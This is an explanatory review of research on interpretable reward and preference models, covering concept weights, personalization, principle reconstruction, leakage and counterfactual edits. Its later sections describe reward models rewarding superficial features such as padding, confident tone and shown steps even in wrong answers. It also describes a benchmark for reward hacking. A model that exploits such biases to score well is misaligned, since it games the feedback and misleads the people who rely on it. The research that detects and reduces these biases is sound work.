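4. **Scoring.** The model compares pairs of options on one concept at a time, such as which film has more humour. Each option gets about 30 comparisons, and the method discards a verdict that changes when the options swap places. A Bradley–Terry model then turns the verdicts into a score for each option.
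5. **Fitting directions.** An embedding model represents each option as a list e of 4,096 numbers. For each concept, the method finds the direction v that minimises Σ(s − v·e)² + α‖v‖², where s is the option's concept score and α penalises long directions.

After the last step, scoring a film on humour only requires multiplying its embedding by the humour direction, without calling a language model again. This works on new films only if the directions generalise, which the experiments did not test because participants chose among the same 100 films.

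The reasons in step 2 are a language model's guesses about a large and diverse group of people, so the list can miss real reasons. The ten film concepts include emotional depth, action, humour, suspense and visual spectacle. The embedding model's input text also names each film's director and leading actors, but no concept covers them. Someone who picks films for a favourite actor would be hard to describe with this list.

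### Coverage and independence

Wojtowicz and colleagues used two main measures to check a set of concept directions. Coverage is the share of the variation among options that the directions capture:

coverage = tr(VᵀCV) / tr(C)

C is the covariance matrix of the differences between the embeddings of two randomly drawn options, and V holds the concept directions, made perpendicular so that overlaps are not counted twice. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions with the highest possible coverage, so it is a natural benchmark.

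Independence is the share of one concept's variation that the other concepts cannot predict. For concept j, it is

1 / ([Ĉ⁻¹]ⱼⱼ · Ĉⱼⱼ), where Ĉ = VᵀCV.

If a set has only two concepts and their correlation is 0.6, each has an independence of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Lower independence makes it harder to learn separate weights for the overlapping concepts.

| Domain | Concepts | Coverage (%) | Coverage as a share of PCA's (%) | Average independence |
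|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1 | 57.8 | 0.876 |
| Films | 10 | 14.6 | 46.8 | 0.835 |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2 | 53.0 | 0.902 |
| Language-model responses | 15 | 6.2 | 14.4 | 0.540 |

The results are worst for language-model responses, the material that most preference models judge. The list of concepts for responses includes both practicality and actionability, and both conciseness and efficiency, so some overlap is unsurprising. Practicality has an independence of only 0.38. The analysis used just 50 responses, and Wojtowicz and colleagues ran no experiment with people in this domain.

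Neither measure uses anyone's preferences. A concept that explains much of the variation among films could matter far less to viewers' choices than one that explains little. The only way to tell whether the concepts are the right ones is to test how well they predict real choices.

### Combining choices with edits

To learn a person's weights, the method converts each choice into a list u of concept differences, the chosen option's values minus the rejected option's. It then finds the weights w that minimise

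−Σ log σ(w·u) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − m‖²

The first two terms are the Bradley–Terry loss and a penalty on large weights. The third pulls the weights towards m, a summary of what the person has said about their preferences. A larger μ gives these statements more influence relative to the person's choices.

The statements come from a panel that appears after each choice and shows the three concepts on which the options differed most. Suppose someone picks an action comedy over a quiet drama. The three statements might be that they love action, like humour and aren't into emotional depth. If they chose the film only for its jokes, the first and third statements are wrong.

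Wojtowicz and colleagues tried two ways of correcting such statements. In one, people could only affirm or remove a statement. In the other, they could move it to any of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love". Each level has a numerical value, and a removed statement counts as 0. The entry in m for a concept is the average of its values across all the times it appeared. For example, if "love" is worth 2, "like" 1 and "indifferent" 0, someone who answered "love", "indifferent" and "like" about action gets an average of 1. The method then rescales m to the same overall size as the weights learned from choices alone.

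### The two experiments

Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance. In one experiment, 450 people compared actions in everyday moral dilemmas and said which was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people said which of two films they would rather watch right now. Each person made 20 choices. To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted the weights to 19 of the choices, predicted the one left out, and repeated this until they had predicted all 20.

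A third of the participants only made choices. For this group, the researchers compared the concept directions with ten random directions in the same embedding. The concept directions were more accurate by 8.1 points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films.

The other participants could edit the model's statements, so their results compare concept weights learned with and without the edits. The table gives the gain in accuracy for two versions of the analysis. The tuned version used settings, such as μ, chosen with other participants' data. The live version used the settings that ran in people's browsers during the experiment. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

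| Editing group | Gain, tuned (points) | Gain, live (points) | Preference for the edited profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | 2.3 | 1.1* | 0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7* | 0.1* | 1.07 |
| Films, five levels | 2.6 | 0.5* | 1.37 |

With tuned settings, editing by level helped in both domains, while affirming or removing helped only on dilemmas. The edits helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from, and their advantage shrank as more were added. A developer would need a pilot study to tune the settings for a new domain, and Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest about 50 people.

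Some of the gain might come from the model's original statements rather than the person's edits. The model fills in each statement from the choice the person has just made. Even if someone affirmed every statement, m would still summarise how the chosen options differed from the rejected ones, and pulling the weights towards that summary could improve accuracy by itself. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared the edited model only with one that had no such summary. Repeating the analysis with every statement left as the model first wrote it would show how much the corrections contributed.

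### Approval is not evidence of accuracy

The last column of the table comes from a comparison at the end of each session. Participants saw two profiles of their preferences, one learned with their edits and one without, and said on a six-point scale which felt more accurate. Positive numbers mean they favoured the edited profile. All four groups preferred it, the two film groups most strongly.

These profiles used the live settings, so the live column is the one to compare with people's opinions. Only one of the four groups had a reliable gain in accuracy under those settings. The film groups had the smallest gains and the strongest preferences. Participants also rated the edited model's predictions higher, although each person rated only one prediction from each model.

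One possible reason is that people recognised their own words. A person who has just told the model that they love suspense will probably agree with a profile that puts suspense near the top. The edited profile might also be a better description in ways that 20 choices can't show, since someone who generally loves suspense may not want it tonight. Either way, approval of a profile can't replace testing its predictions. The same applies to a model that people call interpretable because its explanations sound right.

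People can be wrong about what drives their choices. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people which of two emails they would rather have an AI system draft. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, narrowly ahead of the effort of writing. In their 750 choices, effort had the strongest effect and urgency had almost none. A model that weighted four factors by their stated importance predicted 57.7 per cent of the choices, slightly below the 58.9 per cent for a model with equal weights. A model with weights based on behaviour predicted 61.3 per cent. These gaps are small, but they are no evidence that people's own rankings improve a model.

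### Missing comparisons

Ten random directions are a weak baseline because, on average, they cover only 10/4,096 of the variation among options, or about 0.24 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent for the concepts. PCA is a stronger baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the concepts predicted dilemma choices better than the same number of principal components and film choices about equally well, so using named directions did not reduce accuracy.

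They also describe the gain over random directions as an improvement on ordinary preference learning. But ordinary learning would use all 4,096 coordinates of the embedding, with a penalty on large weights to make it workable with 20 choices. Neither experiment includes such a model, so the results do not show whether reducing the embedding to ten concepts helps or hurts.

They also did not test whether a set of concepts from one domain works in another. Film concepts such as visual spectacle have no obvious use in a moral dilemma. Efficiency and creativity appear in the lists for both dilemmas and language-model responses, but with different definitions. An efficient action is quick and uses few resources, while an efficient response is quick to read and easy to put into practice.

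The experiments also don't include a model with one set of weights for everybody, so they can't separate personal preferences from shared ones. For example, most people may favour moral integrity in a dilemma. A model that learns this from one person's choices will predict that person's next choice better without having learned anything particular to them.

### Reward basis decomposition

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, make this separation explicit. Their model gives answer y to request x the following score for user i:

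rᵢ(x, y) = e(x, y)·V(w̄ + dᵢ)

Here e is the answer's embedding from an existing reward model, and V is a small set of directions that all users share. The weights have a shared part, w̄, and an adjustment for each user, dᵢ. Calderon and colleagues' model also has a shared part, but its adjustments are for each domain. Setting every dᵢ to zero leaves a model of the whole population, and the drop in accuracy measures how much the adjustments contribute.

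Weights can be negative, so two users can have opposite preferences along the same direction. If the shared weight w̄ is 0.5, a user with an adjustment of 0.3 has a weight of 0.8, and a user with an adjustment of −0.9 has a weight of −0.4. An earlier method, LoRe, requires nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so with only one direction, every user has a weight of 1 and the same modeled preferences.

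The directions in V come from preference data and have no names. Mixing them and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change any prediction, so an individual direction has no fixed meaning. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only the combined population direction, Vw̄, and each user's own direction, V(w̄ + dᵢ).

They first checked that the method could find individual preferences where they were known to exist. They created 60 artificial users with different likes and dislikes over ten concepts, and had all of them judge the same answers. In one run, a single direction for everyone predicted 52 per cent of the choices, while each user's own direction predicted 91 per cent. Over four runs, a user's own direction was on average 40 points more accurate than another user's at predicting that user's choices. But when they tried to match each learned direction to the artificial user whose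 choices it was learned from, about half the matches were wrong.

### Little individual signal in real data

On two real datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, a user's own direction did no better than another user's. The Community Alignment test used 200 users with a median of 225 pairs each. The full model was about 3 points more accurate than the existing reward model, but removing every individual adjustment changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Neither relaxing the penalty on the adjustments nor looking only at the 37 users with at least 250 pairs made a difference.

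The team then fitted the shared parts of the model on 140 users and learned an adjustment for each of 60 new users. The existing reward model was right on 63.8 per cent of the new users' pairs.

| Pairs from each new user | Shared direction only (%) | With an individual adjustment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 |

Adapting to the person never helped, and with few pairs it seemed to do some harm, although the differences are close to the variation between runs. The shared direction did transfer to new people.

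The shared direction transferred less well between datasets. In a separate fit, the direction learned from Community Alignment scored 70.5 per cent on that dataset. The direction learned from PRISM scored 59.8 per cent on Community Alignment, below the existing reward model's 63.6 per cent.

PRISM has far less data per user, so Eldagla and colleagues tested whether it had enough. They added an artificial preference to its embeddings, in which one group of users favoured a direction and another rejected it. The method found the preference, and accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. But the added signal was half as large as the typical difference between two answers, which is a lot for one direction. The test does not rule out weaker preferences, or ones the embedding represents in another form.

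When they tried to repeat LoRe's results, they also found a fault in its released code. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could appear to work by using the punctuation to pick the winner. After the team corrected this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98 to 59 per cent, no better than the existing reward model. LoRe's developers confirmed in correspondence that the fault had affected their published figures.

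### Putting names to the shared direction

Eldagla and colleagues compared the population direction with directions for 11 named concepts. To make each concept direction, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differed only in that concept, then averaged the differences between their embeddings. The population direction was more closely aligned with seven of the concepts than a random direction would be. Confidence was the closest, but its cosine was 0.077, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, so the named concepts describe only a small part of what the population direction measures.

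The concept directions also depended on which language model wrote the examples. When two models followed identical prompts for six concepts, the average cosine between their directions for the same concept was 0.67. For the concept of repetition it was −0.25, so the two directions were partly opposite, even though both sets of examples looked correct. Weights to words also relies on one language model to define and score its concepts. Running it again with another model would show whether a person's profile depends on the choice of model.

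### Real differences that are hard to measure

People can want different things even when models fail to predict their individual preferences. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the same PRISM data using 12 named, measurable features, such as length, use of lists and refusal language, and found that people differed consistently in how much they rewarded several of them. On a common scale, the average weight for length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall between 0.06 and 0.40.

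But a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to place that person within the range. When Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations into two halves and estimated the weights from each, the two sets of weights had an average correlation of only 0.021. Simulations where people differed by the estimated amount gave similarly low correlations, so a result this low is expected even if the differences are real.

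Personal weights were correspondingly poor at predicting new choices. A model with the same weights for everyone ranked 65.8 per cent of pairs correctly, and adding weights learned from a person's other conversations lowered this by 0.02 percentage points. No kind of personal information raised accuracy by more than 0.13 points, while improving the shared model raised it by 1.11. Chen and colleagues also cite PRISM-X, which brought back 530 of the participants two years later and found that training on one person's preferences gave only marginal gains over training on everyone's.

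People's statements about themselves were more useful when they were concrete. Ratings of how much they valued general qualities, such as factuality or creativity, did not improve predictions. But participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less. Using such requests produced one of the two 0.13-point gains, and the only gain whose margin of error excluded zero. Asking people in an editing panel whether answers should be shorter might therefore work better than asking how much they value clarity.

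These findings are compatible with the larger gains on films and dilemmas. Tastes in films may vary more than tastes in answers, since someone who hates horror will keep rejecting it, while nearly everyone wants an answer to be relevant. The baselines also differed. Wojtowicz and colleagues compared personal concept weights with personal weights on random directions, while the other two teams compared them with a model of the whole population. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could fit the ten concept weights to the other participants' choices and use them to predict each person's choices. If those weights did nearly as well as personal ones, the concepts would mainly help a model learn what people have in common. Wojtowicz and colleagues have released the participants' data, so the test would not require a new experiment.

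## Does a readable list of concepts tell us how the model decides?

A list of concepts might explain a preference model in three senses. People may be able to understand each entry. They may be able to use the list to predict which answers the model will prefer. Or the concepts may cause the model's preferences, so that changing one of them in an answer changes the answer's score.

These claims need different evidence. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to long answers, and long answers usually contain numbered lists. "Prefers numbered lists" is easy to read and predicts most of the model's choices, but turning a short answer into a numbered list would barely raise its score. People's approval is even weaker evidence, since participants in the film experiment approved of edited profiles that were no more accurate.

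### One list, several decision rules

Inverse Constitutional AI extracts principles from people's choices, but these principles do not specify what to do when two of them conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, divide the process into three roles. A discoverer compares chosen and rejected answers and proposes principles. An annotator, which serves as the concept scorer, applies each principle to each pair of answers and records a vote for one answer or "not applicable". An executor, which does the job of the concept weights, turns the principles or the recorded votes into a decision.

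Suppose three principles apply to a pair of answers. The principle about accurate information, which has been right most often, favours answer A, while the principles about formatting and examples favour answer B. An executor that counts votes picks B, and one that follows the most reliable of the three picks A. A language-model judge that reads the whole list might pick either, and its reply contains only the verdict.

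Clifford and colleagues measured how often this matters, using human choices from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They ran the process with six language models, including GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1, on each dataset, for 18 combinations in total. In each combination, an algorithm used training pairs to select up to 30 principles, and five executors then predicted people's choices on new pairs. The table shows averages over the 18 combinations for the original principles and for a refined set.

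| Executor | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, refined (%) | Agreement with judge, original (%) | Agreement with judge, refined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Most accurate applicable principle | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Many decision trees combined | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
| One decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

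With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs, and the judge was 3.8 points more accurate. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge filled gaps in vague or incomplete lists with its own preferences. If so, some of its accuracy doesn't come from the principles. Running the judge without a list would show how much, but they report no such test. Findeis and colleagues ran one on AlpacaEval and found that the list barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy.

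Overfitting explains another part of the gap. The algorithm selected principles to maximise the accuracy of a majority vote on the training pairs, where the vote scored 69.5 per cent. The vote's accuracy fell by 8.8 points on new pairs, while the judge's fell by only 1.9.

### What refining the principles changes

The refined principles come from a procedure called ICAI+. It tries each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs and discards those that seldom apply or are often wrong. If a principle is only moderately accurate, the discoverer rewrites it using examples of where it succeeded and failed. The original list for AlpacaEval included avoiding unnecessary spacing and using more specific hashtags. Under one refined principle, the better response gives concrete details about features, except when the request asks for brevity or a simple format.

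With these principles, the majority vote's accuracy was within a point of the judge's, and each figure has a margin of error of about two points. But the two executors disagreed on about 22 of every 100 pairs, and each was right on about half of those. Someone who knows the list and the accuracy, but not which executor was used, would therefore often predict the wrong decision for a particular pair.

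Refinement can also make a principle harder to read. Under one refined principle, the annotator prefers accurate, practical instructions unless correctness is the main concern, in which case it prioritises accuracy. That exception seems unlikely to change the vote on any pair of answers. Exceptions also shift some of the executor's work to the annotator, which now has to decide whether brevity matters more than detail before it votes. This may be one reason the executors agreed more often.

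A decision tree small enough to read cannot count votes across a long list of principles, which limits its use as a readable executor. Clifford and colleagues prove that, for odd d, a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote over d principles, or 16,384 for 29 principles. Following the most reliable applicable principle takes only 2d + 1 end points, or 59 for the same list. A tree small enough to inspect will therefore tend to rely on a few principles, even if counting all of them would fit people's choices better.

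Different lists can also predict preferences about equally well. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini each discovered a list and used it to judge new pairs, scoring 65.7 and 66.0 per cent. The first ten principles on DeepSeek's list included understanding the user's concern, attention to relationships, and staying in character. GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. Clifford and colleagues chose these two runs because their scores were so close, which means the runs don't show how common such cases are.

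### When a principle changes meaning with its reader

The votes depend on which model reads the principle. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each discoverer and had all six models apply them to the same pairs. With the original principles, two models agreed 82.8 per cent of the time on whether a principle applied. When both judged that it did, they agreed 72.2 per cent of the time on which answer it favoured. The same model run twice agreed with itself 87.0 per cent of the time on the first question and 80.5 per cent on the second. Refining the principles raised agreement between models on the favoured answer only slightly, to 73.0 per cent, and lowered agreement on whether a principle applied, to 80.9 per cent.

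Much of the disagreement involved the weakest model, GPT-5.4 nano, which agreed with each of the others on the favoured answer only 65 to 67 per cent of the time. DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with one another 78 to 80 per cent of the time, almost as often as an average model agreed with itself. The margins of error for these pairs are 7 to 10 points, and the stronger models may agree with themselves more often than the average. Still, the results suggest that capable models interpret a principle more consistently than the overall figure implies.

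This matters for transfer because a developer can copy the text of a principle to a new system without copying its meaning. Suppose a developer fits concept weights to votes from GPT-4o, then uses a cheaper model to score answers in a new domain. The list is the same, but up to a third of the votes may differ, so the old weights apply to different measurements. If accuracy falls, the developer may conclude that people in the new domain want different things. Rescoring some of the original pairs with the cheaper model would separate the effect of changing models from a difference in preferences, since people's preferences on those pairs have not changed.

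Accuracy can persist when the judge changes, as it did when Sun and colleagues gave their criteria and weights to four other judges. But overall accuracy does not show that the new judge reached each decision for the same reasons. The experiment by Clifford and colleagues also compares models rather than domains, so it cannot show whether one model interprets "clear" the same way in a recipe and a contract.

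### When a concept's score carries other information

The leakage described earlier can affect even a perfectly consistent scorer. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One of its concepts is tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept on the list records. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. Its recommendations improve, but a doctor who corrects the grade also unknowingly removes the information about spread.

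The low factuality score that GPT-3.5 gave the answer "Robots" may be a similar case. If an inspector corrected it by giving both answers about Java the same factuality score, the better answer's lead would fall from 0.93 to 0.51, and its probability of winning from 0.72 to 0.62. The correction would make the factuality score accurate but the prediction worse. GPT-3.5 had not been trained on these preferences, so leakage doesn't require the joint training that causes it in the cancer example.

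Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c is the true value of the concepts, ĉ is the model's scores for them, y is the outcome to predict, and H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains. Leakage is therefore how much the model's scores help to predict the outcome for someone who already knows the true concept values.

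Suppose a set of answers are all equally clear, but only half are accurate, and accuracy is not on the list of concepts. People choose 90 per cent of the accurate answers and 10 per cent of the inaccurate ones. If we know only that an answer is clear, the probability that people chose it is 0.5, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. But if the model gives the accurate answers a clarity score of 0.9 and the others 0.7, anyone who sees the score can predict the choice with a probability of 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits. The leakage is the difference, 0.53 bits. If the model had given every answer the same clarity score, leakage would be zero.

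To estimate leakage, Makonnen and colleagues trained two classifiers to predict the outcome. One used only the true concepts, and the other also used the model's scores. The estimate is the difference between their average losses. They tested this method on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information the scores contained, with 30 levels of leakage in each setting. The estimates generally fell when the true leakage fell, most reliably when the classifiers used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. With other classifiers, some estimates were negative, though true leakage cannot be.

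In a preliminary test with trained concept bottleneck models, also on artificial data, leakage fell as training put more weight on predicting the concepts correctly. This is consistent with the drift in Koh and colleagues' x-ray models. Parisini and colleagues also distinguish leakage about the outcome from leakage about other concepts, as when a clarity score also contains information about how accurate an answer is. They report that their measures of both kinds predict how models respond to corrections.

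The formula would be harder to apply to a real preference model, because nobody knows the true concept values. Human ratings could stand in for them, but errors in the ratings would look like leakage. If readers mislabel some clear answers as unclear and the scorer gets them right, adding its scores to the ratings will improve predictions of people's choices, even though the scores measure only clarity. Calderon and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about concepts, so a developer would probably need several ratings per answer.

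### Editing an answer to see what changes the score

Researchers can test whether a concept causes a model's preference by changing that concept in an answer and scoring the answer again. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) did this for 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picked out the relevant words in an answer and then rewrote the answer around them, making the reward model's preferred answer worse or the other answer better.

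An edit to one of the answers is called a counterfactual if it flips the model's preference and a semifactual if it doesn't. Suppose a model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.2. If making A less clear lowers its score to 1.6, the model still prefers A, so the edit is a semifactual. If making A more harmful lowers its score to 0.9, the model prefers B, so the edit is a counterfactual. Harmlessness therefore mattered more than clarity to this choice, at least for edits of this size.

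Jiang and colleagues applied the method to three small reward models and three datasets. In 80 per cent of the comparisons about helpfulness and 69 per cent of those about harmlessness, they found edits of each answer that reversed the model's preference. Random rewrites by GPT-4o did so in 21 and 22 per cent. On HelpSteer2, which has much longer answers, their method succeeded in only 33 per cent of comparisons.

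How often editing an attribute reverses a model's preference indicates how sensitive the model is to that attribute. Only one of the three models had trained on the harmlessness dataset, and when its preferred answers were made worse, it was most sensitive to attributes such as harmlessness and private information. This is a useful check because the researchers knew from the model's training what to expect.

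In one comparison, that model and an earlier version both preferred an answer that withheld private information about a phone number. Making this answer less polite or less assertive reversed the earlier model's preference. The later model's preference reversed only when the edits concerned private information or informativeness. The two models had made the same choice for different reasons, which no one could have told from their original scores.

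The method also revealed faults in larger models. Some edits inserted "the hell" into replies such as "What do you mean?". On 110 such replies, models preferred the rude version in 15 per cent of cases (a leading 8-billion-parameter model) to 75 per cent (one of the small models). Jiang and colleagues left using such findings to correct a model to future work.

These edits do not isolate an attribute perfectly. GPT-4o was instructed to make the edited answer better or worse than the other one overall, as well as on the chosen attribute, so a rewrite meant to reduce clarity might also drop useful content. The chance of a flip also depends on the size of the edit and how close the original scores were. A flip rate therefore isn't a concept weight, and flip rates from different datasets may not be comparable.

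### Training a model to explain another model's scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to read two answers and describe what the reward model might have rewarded, without using a fixed list of attributes. It checks each description by editing the answers. Adding the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score.

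For example, a user asked for the solution to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is v = −1. One answer worked through several steps and got 24, while the other just gave 4. A reward model scored the first answer 4.8 and the second 2.4. The explainer's proposed reason for the gap was the step-by-step explanation. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6. Both answers were wrong, so this is good evidence that an answer can score highly for showing its steps even when its result is incorrect.

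He and colleagues first trained the explainer to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. The explainer then proposed explanations for 4,000 pairs, and the researchers used the edits to sort these explanations by whether they passed both tests. Further training made the explainer more likely to produce explanations like those that passed. It can now explain a new pair without running the edits again.

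They evaluated three explanations for each of 300 new pairs. They repeated the edits, and also gave another language model one explanation at a time and asked which answer fitted it better, to check whether this was the answer the reward model preferred. The table gives the range of results across three reward models, with Qwen3-4B as the explainer.

| Source of the explanation | Points to the preferred answer (%) | Passes both edits (%) |
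|---|---|---|
| Attributes from Jiang and colleagues' list | 72.1–74.5 | 19.2–23.1 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6–79.2 | 35.0–38.1 |
| Explainer after imitating GPT-4o | 60.8–78.5 | 27.1–38.0 |
| Explainer after learning from edits | 86.2–91.6 | 41.4–48.4 |

Learning from the edits improved both measures. The best explainer pointed to the preferred answer about nine times in ten, but passed both edits less than half the time. An explanation can therefore identify the preferred answer by describing a real difference between the answers, even if that difference had little effect on the score.

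The tests are lenient, because an edit passes if the score moves in the right direction by any amount. If irrelevant edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would pass both tests by luck. He and colleagues do not report how often irrelevant edits passed. The older attributes probably did badly in part because a name such as "verbosity" does not show whether more or less of it should raise the score. Jiang and colleagues had inferred the direction from the edits instead of stating it in advance.

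### Using explanations to remove biases

To look for biases, He and colleagues also kept the explanations that passed both edits on pairs where the reward model disagreed with human preferences. For one model, they found six biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, adding unrequested applications, sounding decisive, and giving precise ranges of uncertainty.

To reduce such biases, the researchers took pairs from an existing preference dataset and gave the rejected answer a superficial feature that reward models tend to favor, without otherwise improving it. They then trained reward models on equal numbers of edited and ordinary pairs. The edited pairs taught the models to prefer the better answer even when the worse one had the superficial advantage. As a control, they trained the same models on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. RewardHackBench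 and JudgeBiasBench test for biases, while JudgeBench tests general ability.

| Reward model | Further training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | None | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| FsfairX | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| FsfairX | Half edited pairs | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
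| RM-Mistral-7B | Half edited pairs | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork V2, 1.7B | None | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| Skywork V2, 1.7B | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| Skywork V2, 1.7B | Half edited pairs | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs alone produced at least about three-fifths of each improvement. The edited pairs made a larger difference on JudgeBiasBench, adding 5.3 and 4.4 points beyond the control for the first two models. They barely helped Skywork, which started with the highest scores.

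The experiment shows that training against named biases can work, but not that a developer needs an explainer to find those biases. Researchers already knew that reward models can favour padding and confident language. A control group trained against a list of well-known biases would show how much the explainer added.

### Are a few linear weights easier to audit?

Even if a list of concepts is an imperfect explanation, a weighted sum over a few of them may be easier to audit than a dense score. An inspector can see exactly how much each concept adds to the sum, and can change a weight without retraining the scorer. By contrast, He and colleagues needed hundreds of edited pairs and further training to change how a dense model responded to padding.

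Clifford and colleagues' results also suggest that a simple rule can be used without losing much accuracy. With refined principles, a majority vote is about one percentage point less accurate than the judge, and an inspector can list every vote behind a decision.

This advantage depends on the length of the list and the quality of the scores. A person can read Go and colleagues' 14 weights in a minute, but not Sun and colleagues' 1,024 criteria. As with ArmoRM and SARM, we can be certain about cause and effect only in the final sum, not in the scores that go into it or in people's reasons for their choices.

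Edits could help check whether each score measures only its own concept. A developer could insert a factual error into an answer without making it less clear, then score it again on every concept. The factuality score should fall and the clarity score should stay the same. If the clarity score falls too, it probably also reflects factuality. Jiang and colleagues and He and colleagues did not test this because they ran their edits on models with a single score, but their method would need little change.

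Reading a model can expose a fault. Bewley and Lecue found one in the decision tree for their simulated car, but they were experts examining a model they had built. Clifford and colleagues did not measure whether their principles let people audit a model, and they note that human interpretability is difficult to measure. In the study by He and colleagues, a language model graded the quality of the explanations.

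Researchers could test this directly by planting a known fault, such as a reward for padding, in both a concept-based model and a dense one. Some participants would see the concept scores and weights, and others would see the dense model's scores before and after edits. The researchers would measure how many people found the fault, how long they took, and how well they then predicted each model's choices on new pairs. They should also include models with no planted fault, to check how often people report a problem that isn't there.
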